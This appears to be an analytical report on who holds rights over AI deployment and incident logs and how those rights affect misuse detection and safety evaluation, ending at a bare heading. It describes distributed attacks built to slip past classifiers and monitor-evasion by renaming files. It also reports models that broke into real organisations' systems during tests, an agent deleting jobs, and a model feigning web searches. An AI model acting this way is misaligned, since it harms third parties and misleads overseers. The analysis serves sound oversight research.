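# Property rights in AI deployment and incident data and their effect on safety monitoring

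## What are deployment and incident data, and who has rights over them?

Deployment data are the records created when people or programs use an AI model: prompts, outputs, the actions an AI agent takes, metadata such as times and account numbers, and the flags that safety software attaches to suspicious activity. Incident data are the records of an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, including the logs needed to explain it. The two overlap because an ordinary log becomes incident data once somebody discovers that the model did something harmful, which may be weeks later.

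Several parties have a claim on these records. The developer is the company that trains a model and offers it to others. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work or product. Often a cloud company acts as an intermediary and runs the model on its servers. The people whose words or personal details appear in the logs also have a claim, as do governments that want to inspect the logs. Developers use deployment data to catch misuse and to learn how their models behave outside the laboratory, so rules about who may keep or see the data also affect safety monitoring. It is an open question whether restricting firms' rights over the data leaves less of it for safety, and the answer depends largely on which right a restriction removes.

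### The records one coding agent leaves

Suppose a bank gives its engineers a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read code, change it and run commands. The agent is Claude Code and the model is Claude Fable 5.2, both from the developer Anthropic. The bank accesses the model through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts models from many developers. An engineer asks the agent to fix a failing test in the payments system.

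| Record | What it contains here | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The engineer's request and the files the agent attaches to it | AWS, for up to 30 days; the bank, if it has switched on its own logging |
| Output | The model's replies and proposed code | The same two |
| Tool call | The command the agent runs, and the result | The bank's own machines; AWS, since commands and results travel inside outputs and prompts; any outside service the tool contacts |
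| Metadata | Time, account, model, volume of use | AWS and the bank |
| Classifier flag | An automated warning that a request resembles misuse | AWS |
| Incident note | A staff member's account of what went wrong | The bank, and whoever it tells |

AWS keeps the 30-day copy of the bank's prompts and outputs because Fable 5.2 is one of a few models whose developer requires human review, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS staff may read the copy, but AWS does not pass it to Anthropic. AWS stores no copy for customers that qualify for zero data retention, a contract under which the developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. What AWS keeps also depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic for the earlier Fable 5 and 5.1, but for most OpenAI models it keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged.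 A bank that switched developers could therefore leave a much smaller record with AWS.

The bank may not have its own copy. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a log of full requests, responses and metadata that stays in the customer's account, but it is off by default. Claude Code can separately export usage and tool activity to the customer's systems, according to Anthropic's documentation, but someone at the bank has to configure that too.

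Data from tool calls is the most widely scattered. OpenAI warns customers in its guide to data controls that whatever an agent sends to a third party's tool server falls under that third party's retention policy. OpenAI also distinguishes customer content from "system data", which covers account details, usage statistics and similar metadata, and a customer's choice of storage region does not apply to system data. OpenAI's zero-retention option removes customer content from its monitoring logs. But OpenAI classes a classifier's verdict as metadata derived from content, so on that wording a flag could outlast the text that triggered it, and an investigator would have no way to find out what had looked wrong.

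Who holds these data can change. In June 2026 a customer who wanted Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send its prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, as reported in InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). For every earlier model on Bedrock, the data had stayed with AWS. By December AWS was again keeping the data. New contract terms and a new setting were enough to change the holder of the bank's log twice in six months.

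### Property as a bundle of rights

Lawyers commonly describe property as a bundle of separate rights that different people can hold at once. A tenant may live in a flat and keep strangers out of it, but may not sell it. For a log, the rights that count are these:

- access: to read the record
- use: to do something with it, such as train a model or search for misuse
- exclusion: to keep others away from it
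- transfer: to sell it or hand it on
- deletion: to destroy it, or to make someone else do so

Large banks have bargained over these rights one by one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that eight members of a financial-sector security group, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs and Citi, spent months negotiating with Anthropic over who holds the data, who holds the encryption keys, what automated review can see and when a human may look. Under the resulting arrangement, as Metz describes it in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the customer stores the logs and holds the keys, while Anthropic's software periodically scans the logs. Anthropic receives an alert if a scan finds something but cannot open the data, so it has a narrow right of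 use without a right of access.

Standard contracts divide the rights less visibly. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business customer "retains all rights to its Inputs" and "owns its Outputs". This clause holds only "as between the parties", and Anthropic gives the customer its interest in the outputs "if any", which leaves open whether anyone can own machine-written text. Other clauses govern what Anthropic may do with the customer's content. Anthropic may not train models on it, and must keep it confidential and destroy it on request, except for backups and whatever the law obliges it to keep. If a court or a statute demands disclosure, Anthropic may comply, but must tell the customer unless the law forbids it.

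Anthropic's supplementary *Service Specific Terms* partly reverse this. They let the company designate certain "Covered Models", for which it "may retain and perform safety reviews on" inputs and outputs regardless of any earlier promise of zero retention, and this includes models on cloud platforms. Anthropic therefore appears to have a contractual right to keep and review the logs of the bank's agent, but AWS holds those logs and does not currently share them. The bank owns its outputs, but it cannot use that ownership to prevent a copy from being kept for a month.

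Rights over a single transcript can also change later. Even under zero retention, Anthropic may keep a Claude Code session for up to two years if it is flagged for a policy violation. If an engineer submits the session as feedback, Anthropic keeps it for five years and may use the feedback to improve its products.

Consumer plans divide these rights differently. Anthropic already retained inputs and outputs on those plans before it changed its rules for businesses in June 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, reads the consumer terms as allowing Anthropic to train on chats unless the user opts out. Even then, by its reading, Anthropic may train on chats that the user submits as feedback or that Anthropic flags for safety review. On that reading, a safety flag expands Anthropic's right to use the chats that safety staff most want.

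### Why no single law settles ownership

A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it does not govern what a regulator, a thief or a customer of the bank may do with the log. Other bodies of law, which serve different purposes, cover some of these cases, but none of them makes anyone the owner of a log as a whole.

Trade secret law protects information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes steps to keep secret. The bank's payment code and the rules that determine what the developer's classifier flags probably both qualify. One log can contain both, which gives each firm a reason to stop the other from publishing it. The protection is narrower than ownership because it applies to people who wrongfully obtain or reveal the secret but not to those who work out the same information independently. Governments can also compel disclosure in some circumstances,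 and firms may respond with a takings claim, arguing that the state has taken private property without compensation.

Privacy law gives rights to the person the data describe. If the failing payment test contained a real customer's name and account number, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would give that customer the right to see the data and, with exceptions, to have them erased, whichever company's server they were on. The bank has most of the duties under the regulation because it decides why and how to process the data, and a supplier that processes them for the bank must follow the bank's instructions. The customer's rights cover only personal data, not the rest of the code or the log of an agent that damaged a database containing no personal details.

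The EU Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, is the closest thing to a general law on who may use machine-generated data, and it too assigns rights without naming an owner. People and firms that use a connected product, such as a car or a factory robot, can obtain the data it generates and pass them to a third party. The manufacturer may use the non-personal data only under a contract with the user. A coding agent is not a connected product, so these provisions don't help the bank. A separate part of the Act lets customers of cloud services take their data with them when they change provider. This covers inputs, outputs and metadata generated by their use, but not the provider's trade secrets. A hosted model probably counts as a cloud service, in which case a European bank could claim its transcripts, though it would have a weaker case for the workings of the classifier that flagged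 them. The Act also lets public bodies request data from companies in cases of exceptional need, such as an emergency.

Some people in the security industry would like a simpler principle. In Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*, Donald McFarlane, a board member of the firm Xcape, proposes treating a customer's data as a "digital bailment". A bailment arises when someone leaves property with another party who must look after it and give it back, as when a coat is left with a cloakroom attendant. "Possession is not ownership," McFarlane says. The analogy suits the prompt fairly well, but it fits the rest of the log badly, because the developer's model generated the outputs and someone's classifier produced the flag after the customer handed over the prompt.

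### When the logs are for sale: Character.AI

The right to transfer data gets little attention while a company is solvent. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, and faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had contributed to the suicides of two children. The company proposed to sell or license substantially all of its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the court notice reproduced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

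Those assets included the chats. In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the planned auction. The Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL CHALLENGES PLAN TO AUCTION OFF CHARACTER.AI USERS’ PRIVATE CHATS* (2026) lists the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, among the data for sale. The data also included IP addresses and safety records, in the form of risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The attorneys general complained that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour deletion requests, and could resell the data.

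It was unclear whether Character.AI had the right to sell its users' data. Its privacy policy allowed it to disclose information in connection with a sale of company assets, but the company told users on its website that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy*). The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court, which can restrict or block a sale of user data (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The judge agreed on 17 November but gave the ombudsman a narrower remit than the states wanted (Sullivan, 2026, *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*). Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy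 Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, argued that the court should halt the sale of both data and models until it knew whether the company had lawfully collected what it was selling.

Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for its platform, at over $32 million, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. Disney is to pay $20 million for a package that includes a technology licence. Adult users' chat histories move to Smirks and Pangs so that the service can continue, and Character.AI denies that this amounts to selling data to a data buyer. The deal excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, but this depends on the company correctly identifying which users are minors.

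The sale is not final. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, but on 3 December the states and the ombudsman asked for a seven-day delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). The bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe offers a recent precedent for a compromise. Its co-founder and a non-profit institute won the auction for its customers' DNA data with a $305 million bid and accepted new limits on the data's use, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025).

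Keeping children's chats from a buyer protects the children's privacy, but it complicates safety monitoring because those chats are also evidence of how the chatbots treated minors. The announcement does not specify who will hold them once the business has gone.

### Three ways to restrict a firm's rights

Restricting a firm's data rights can mean several different things. *Limits on keeping* are rules or contracts that stop a firm from collecting or storing data. Zero data retention is the main example. *Limits on use*, such as the ban on training in Anthropic's commercial terms, let the firm hold data but restrict what it can use them for. *Duties to disclose* force the firm to show data to a government, a court, researchers or the public, which takes away part of its right to exclude others.

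Suppose a thief steals the credentials of one of the bank's engineers. Over two weeks, the thief uses the coding agent to map the payments system through forty small requests that each look like routine maintenance.

Under a strict retention limit, a classifier can inspect each request as it arrives, but the text is then deleted. If none of the forty requests looks suspicious alone, nobody can compare them later, and when the bank discovers the theft it has only its own logs. In practice such limits have exceptions. For example, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier identifies as possible child sexual abuse material, even for zero-retention customers. But an exception that depends on a flag would not preserve the forty requests if none of them was flagged.

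A limit on how the developer may use the log leaves the log in place, and its effect depends on which use it forbids. A ban on training on the log doesn't affect this investigation. A ban on human review hinders it, because software may pick out the pattern but no one at the developer can read the requests and judge whether they are an attack or a migration project. AWS publishes a ready-made policy for organisations that accept storage but not human review. A bank that adopts it loses access to the Fable models, so the restriction reduces the bank's use of the models rather than the developer's monitoring of them.

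A duty to disclose does not help detect the thief. It applies afterwards and gives access to people who had none before, such as a regulator comparing reports from several banks. But it covers only records that exist, so a limit on keeping records can make the duty ineffective unless the law that imposes it also specifies what the firm must record.

Rules about who can use or demand logs also affect what firms log and keep. A company that may not train on its logs has one less commercial reason to pay for storing them. Companies may also prefer to log less if they expect to hand the logs to a court or a regulator. But limits on use can also increase storage, because customers who trust those limits may agree to storage that they would otherwise refuse. OpenAI's "Private Retention" offers this exchange by keeping customer content in encrypted logs and excluding it from human review unless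 the law requires otherwise.

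## What do safety monitoring and evaluation need the data for?

How much a data retention limit hinders safety work depends on what the safety team would have done with the records. Developers use deployment data for four main jobs with widely different requirements. The periods below are rough and are based on the cases in this section.

| Job | What the developer must store | For how long | Must a person read it? |
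|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a single request | Nothing once the model has answered | Seconds | No |
| Cross-request detection | Scores and other metadata for all requests, and the text of suspicious ones | Days to weeks | Usually, before the developer closes an account |
| Searching old records for a newly discovered failure | Full transcripts, including those that nothing flagged | Months, sometimes a year | Yes, but only the few that software picks out |
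| Building evaluations from real traffic | A representative sample of conversations and, for agents, the files and tool results around them | Until the developer tests its next model | Rarely |

### Blocking a single request

A classifier scores a prompt or a draft output, and the developer's system refuses the request if the score passes a threshold. This happens while the request is being processed, so it works under zero data retention. But engineers need some real examples to measure how often the classifier is wrong.

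Safety classifiers can block dangerous requests, but they cannot reliably work out a user's intent from highly technical ones, according to Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In May 2026 the company's biological safety classifier blocked a user who wanted help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more transmissible. In two other cases, the classifier mostly let through requests from researchers who used Anthropic's Claude models to study or redesign toxins, work that could lead to medicines or to weapons. Anthropic had designed it that way, to keep novices away from known weapons without stopping legitimate biology. The company now wants to add evidence from outside the request, such as who the user is and what else the account has done.

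### Cross-request detection

Some misuse, like the thief's forty small requests to the bank's coding agent, is visible only when someone examines many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes another example, in which a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic gave this as a reason for the 30-day storage rule it introduced in June 2026. It abandoned the rule within three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

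Suppose the thief instead uses the bank's account to send ten such variations a day for 30 days. The classifier gives scores from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. Each variation scores about 0.4, so all 300 get through. The bank's engineers send 10,000 ordinary requests a day, and 1% of these also score between 0.3 and 0.8, perhaps because code for security testing looks a little like attack code.

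On a typical day the developer sees about 110 of these mildly suspicious requests instead of 100. The daily number varies by about 10 through chance alone, so one day's excess can't be distinguished from chance. Over 30 days the developer sees 3,300 instead of 3,000, and that excess of 300 is more than five times the usual chance variation of about 55. The excess grows in proportion to the number of days, while chance variation grows only with the square root of the number of days, so a longer window exposes a slower attack. Real traffic is less regular than this, and a busy week before a software release could produce the same excess.

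The developer needs only a score, an account number and a time for each request to do this count. It also needs the text of the requests, or an embedding of each one, to see that the 300 requests were versions of one prompt. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A person then has to judge whether the requests came from the thief or from the bank's own security testers.

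Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a system that does this in real time. It scores each request, turns it into an embedding and groups it with similar requests from any account. The system keeps the most suspicious past requests in each group. Once enough accumulate, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the latest request.

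To test it, Brown and colleagues split cyberattacks among several simulated users and hid them in harmless traffic. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to 1, the system caught 65.8% of the attacks. The best monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. The stored records therefore helped, but less than one might expect from the case for retention. The false-alarm rate was also high, at 1.47% of harmless conversations. A service with a million conversations a day would wrongly interrupt nearly 15,000 of them. The researchers also found that the system's advantage narrows at very large volumes of harmless traffic.

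A developer may not need to keep everything to get this benefit. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compares a detector that looks only at a user's most recent requests with one that keeps the user's most suspicious prompts, however old. The first is easy to defeat, because the attacker can send harmless messages until the incriminating ones drop out of view. The second works much better. A short list kept for a long time may therefore be more useful than a complete log kept briefly, although the list depends on the classifier giving the right prompts a high score. The models' own refusals are no substitute for this memory. In the tests in *Magnet* (2026), refusals made up a smaller share of failed attacks when the attacker spread the same requests over several sessions.

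### Which misuse cases needed stored records?

Storing data most clearly protects customers when their credentials are stolen, because the attacker's requests arrive under the customer's name. Anthropic describes criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters who used one stolen API key, the code that gives a program access to a model, for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In a separate campaign, a political hacker used only stolen keys for a month, with software that mixed the attack traffic with the rightful owners' traffic.

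In its August risk report, Anthropic said that it caught several attacks on customers through compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests over time, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This is direct evidence that stored records mattered, although it comes from a company that was defending its right to keep them.

For most cases in the September report, the need for stored records is a matter of inference. Some findings clearly depended on them:

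- Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science.
- A Chinese company ran over 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 fake personas over two weeks. No single exchange revealed the deception, because the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app.
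- A buyer of military components for Russian customers sent requests for quotes and supplier details that seemed "individually mundane". This case is less clear-cut, because the buyer also used Claude on briefings that openly discussed evading trade controls.

In other cases, the live classifier led Anthropic to the virus researchers, and an outside group's tip led it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find networks of fake accounts. Even in these cases, investigators wanted records once they knew where to look.

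The virus case also shows why threat reports can't be used to estimate how much misuse zero retention hides, since Anthropic can report only the misuse it was able to see. The user belonged to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and the platform used a zero-retention service to conceal what they were asking. Anthropic was able to investigate because the platform's developers did some of their own work through accounts outside that service. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the scientists continued to reach its models through zero-retention partners.

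### Searching old records after a new kind of failure

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, staff had found three intrusions into the systems of real organisations, across six runs. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

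The earliest of these intrusions happened in April and went undetected for about three months, as Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to the company. In August, Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, when it realised that its search had missed some. The missed transcripts included a fourth intrusion, from January. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it would have had no record of the January intrusion or the earliest April one.

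Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude to examine more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. People did not have to read most of the transcripts, but the software needed the text to search.

The full transcripts also led Anthropic to change its explanation of the intrusions. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. Researchers later restarted the models from points partway through the transcripts and altered the evidence they saw, which would not have been possible with only a summary or a classifier score. One model mostly continued its attack when researchers made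 it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

These were Anthropic's own test records, so no customer had a right to delete them, yet the company failed to notice the intrusions for months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in a category of internal traffic of which its monitors checked 0.2%. The episode is good evidence for keeping records, but it also shows that a firm with full rights over its data may not examine it until a competitor's accident prompts it to.

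A second search covered an even longer period, the eleven months when Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models to provide feedback. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of what they would have flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company responded by running a newer model over everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Checking the 133 million exchanges required eleven months of raw text, even though staff read fewer than 100 transcripts.

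Anthropic could not investigate another incident in this way because it did not log the AI use of the employee involved. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of the agent's helpers deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

### Building evaluations from real traffic

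Before releasing a model, developers usually test it on prompts that staff wrote or chose for their difficulty. These tests reveal weaknesses but not how often failures will occur in ordinary use. Models can also recognize that they are being tested. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of traditional test, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations.

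*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) builds tests out of real conversations. The researchers take conversations with the previous model, remove names and other identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers use the failure rate to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Three of the researchers had already written about such "production evaluations" in December 2025.

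When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests made from difficult prompts. Overall, though, they did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live service.

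Agents are harder to test in this way because their behaviour depends on files and tools outside the conversation. OpenAI tried the method on roughly 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, using a language model to imitate the tools. At first, a second model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The second model then chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. A developer that keeps only prompts and outputs could not reproduce an agent's working conditions so closely.

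Data rights determined which conversations the main study could use. OpenAI included only ChatGPT users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A user who opts out of training may therefore also be opting out of safety testing, even though the developer still stores the conversations. Limits on data use can reduce the evidence available for safety evaluation unless the rules distinguish evaluation from training.

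Outsiders can use public data instead, with some loss of accuracy. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### What missing sessions do to the statistics

Suppose a developer checks *n* sessions and finds no incidents. If the true incident rate is *p*, the probability of finding none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%, or about 3/*n* for large *n*. Finding no incidents in 100,000 sessions therefore gives an upper bound of about 3 per 100,000. If the developer has kept only 20,000 sessions, the bound rises to about 15 per 100,000.

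This assumes that the 20,000 sessions resemble the rest. Suppose they all come from consumers, while the 80,000 missing sessions come from businesses that run long agent tasks under zero retention. If one in 1,000 business sessions goes wrong, there are 80 incidents per 100,000 sessions overall, more than five times the supposed upper bound, and the developer's records contain none of them. Collecting more consumer sessions would tighten the bound for consumers but reveal nothing about businesses. A random sample of 20,000 from all 100,000 sessions would be far better evidence, so a rule's effect on safety depends on which sessions it removes as well as how many.

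Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 replies with which to check whether GPT-5.4 had developed any new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would catch anything that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, the audit could rule out new misbehaviour only above a rate of 0.00286%, or about one reply in 35,000. With a fifth of the data, the limit would have been about one in 7,000. Both figures apply only to the kinds of conversation that OpenAI included.

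Full retention would not solve the problem of very rare disasters either. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate, which requires enough stored data to identify them.

### What can developers learn without readable records?

A developer that stores no text can still count how often its classifiers block requests, which shows whether known kinds of misuse are becoming more common. But it cannot run a new classifier on old requests or discover that the old classifier was wrong. Metadata can expose a network of fake accounts that share payment details or send traffic at odd times, but it is less likely to expose a thief who imitates the account owner's normal use. Embeddings preserve some of a text's meaning, but attackers can exploit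 their weaknesses. When Brown and colleagues had people attack an early version of their monitor, the attackers could scatter the parts of one attack among different groups just by renaming files.

Clio, a tool that Anthropic researchers described in December 2024, lets staff see how people use a model without reading their conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The tool then groups similar summaries and gives each group a title and description. Analysts see the groups and their sizes, except groups too small to protect the privacy of the people in them. Anthropic has since let outsiders study usage too. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford.

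Aggregate analysis of this kind works well for common patterns, such as many accounts producing similar spam, but poorly for rare events, because hiding small groups can also hide a single dangerous user. It is also slow. Brown and colleagues rejected repeatedly regrouping all past transcripts for live monitoring because the computation required grows with the square of the number of transcripts. Clio reduces how much people have to read, but it needs the full text of the conversations while it runs, so a developer that deletes each conversation as soon as the model has answered has nothing for it to group.

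## What does economic theory predict when firms lose control over their data?

Storing and searching deployment data costs a developer money, and the search may reveal something the developer would rather not know. Economists have studied both problems, mostly for land, used cars and consumer products. Those who study property rights examine whether people invest in things that others can take or use, and those who study disclosure examine whether a firm will investigate its own product if it must publish the result. Both lines of research give reasons to expect firms with weaker rights over data to do less with it. But this prediction depends on assumptions that are easy to change, and some of them do not hold for AI.

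### The case for strong control

Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, argued that property rights develop when the gain from making people bear the consequences of their actions exceeds the cost of setting up and policing them. His main example is hunting land around Quebec. While people there hunted mostly for food, nobody owned the land. A hunter who took too many animals left fewer for others, but the loss was too small to be worth preventing. The fur trade then raised the value of the animals and the scale of the hunt, and by the early eighteenth century families were claiming separate territories. Some families hunted a different quarter of their land each year and left a tract in the centre as a reserve. On the south-western plains, where the animals were worth less commercially and wandered long distances, no such rights developed.

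Demsetz argued that if anyone may copy a new idea, its originator captures little of the benefit and has little reason to develop it. Similarly, if an AI developer had to give competitors its collection of labelled misuse cases as soon as staff had compiled it, each firm might wait for another to do the work.

A later theory explains how control affects investment when two parties depend on each other. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set it out in the 1986 article *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, and Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990. Contracts cannot cover every future use of an asset, so the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. An owner who can withhold the asset can demand a share of the gains from another party's investment.

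For example, a developer could spend 30 on a detector designed for one bank's coding agent. The detector would save the developer 50 in misuse costs, but it has to run on the bank's logs. If the bank controls the logs, it can wait until the developer has spent the 30 and then ask for half the savings in return for access. The developer expects to keep only 25, so it never builds the detector. If the developer controls the logs, it keeps the full 50 and builds the detector.

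The bank might also consider an investment, such as labelling which suspicious requests came from its own security testers, but it has less reason to invest if the developer controls the result. Taking control away from developers therefore weakens their incentive to invest and strengthens their customers'. On this theory, control should go to the party whose investment matters more.

The developer also does not need every right in the bundle. A guaranteed right to run its software on the logs would be enough to justify building the detector, and customer-held monitoring of the kind that large banks negotiated with Anthropic provides something close to that. Problems arise with uses that nobody foresaw when signing the contract. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for a kind of failure it had only just discovered was such a use, though it was searching its own records.

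### The case against exclusive control

Data is nonrival, meaning that any number of analysts can study the same log. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, argue that society may therefore gain when many firms use the same data, even after allowing for privacy. Firms may still hoard data because they fear that a competitor will use it to displace them. In the model, giving consumers ownership of the data leads to a nearly optimal outcome, because they weigh their privacy against what they can earn by selling the data to several buyers.

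Jones and Tonetti use Tesla as an example in *Consumers should own their data*. They expect that if drivers could sell their driving data to several firms, cars would become safer and self-driving cars would arrive sooner. Tesla would charge more for its cars, but drivers' fees from data sales could offset the higher price.

The same reasoning applies to safety records. A log of an attack on one bank could help every developer recognise the next attack, and the bank's own investigators can still use the log after it is copied. If exclusive control forces ten developers to discover the same technique separately, nine of them repeat work already done, and there are more victims before the later discoveries. A rule that weakens exclusivity could increase the data available for safety even if each firm collects somewhat less.

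It is less certain how far this applies to safety monitoring. Jones and Tonetti treat data as an input that improves a product, as when a firm trains a machine learning system on it. They deliberately leave out data that helps someone make a better-informed decision, and much safety monitoring consists of such decisions, for example whether to close an account. In *Is data nonrivalrous*, the Center for Growth and Opportunity argues that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. This objection has some force here, because copying a detection rule does not use it up, but the rule becomes less valuable once attackers have read it. Consumer ownership also works well only if the owners want to sell. A bank whose logs contain its payment code may prefer to have them deleted rather than sell them at any realistic price.

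### Why silence can reveal bad news

Duties to disclose affect a firm's incentives differently, because they concern information that could hurt the firm. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argues that such duties may be unnecessary. He imagines a seller with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say nothing, but may not lie. A seller with a full box will say so. A seller who promises "at least six" must have exactly six, since a seller with seven would do better to promise seven. Buyers therefore assume the lowest number consistent with the seller's words, and if the seller says nothing, they assume the box is empty.

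Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, shows the same process among many firms. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and all firms are silent, buyers expect the average, 1/2, so every firm above 1/2 discloses its quality. The average among the silent firms then falls to 1/4, so every firm above 1/4 discloses too. This continues until only the very worst firms have nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. Paul Milgrom published a similar result in the same year as Grossman. Dye recalls in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* how surprising both results were at the time.

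Unravelling requires that buyers draw the right inference and can easily check the seller's statements, and that the seller knows the facts. It can fail even when these conditions hold. Hotz and Xiao, in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, find that a firm with a good product may keep quiet if better-informed customers would shop around more and drive prices down.

The condition that matters most for AI is that the seller knows the facts. In Golding's model a firm fails to learn its quality with probability *p*, and buyers cannot distinguish such a firm from one that is hiding a bad result. A firm that does know its quality stays silent if the quality is below some threshold *T*. At the threshold, a firm does equally well by speaking or staying silent, so *T* must equal the average quality of all the silent firms:

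*T* = [*p* × 1/2 + (1 − *p*)*T* × *T*/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*T*]

The solution is *T* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*). If a quarter of firms are ignorant, the informed firms with the worst third of results can pass as ignorant. Even if only 1% are ignorant, the informed firms with the worst 9% of results can do so.

Under zero data retention, a developer can truthfully say that it does not know how often its model misbehaves. This makes ignorance a more believable excuse for silence, and outsiders may be unable to tell such a developer from one that searched its logs, disliked what it found and said nothing.

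### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

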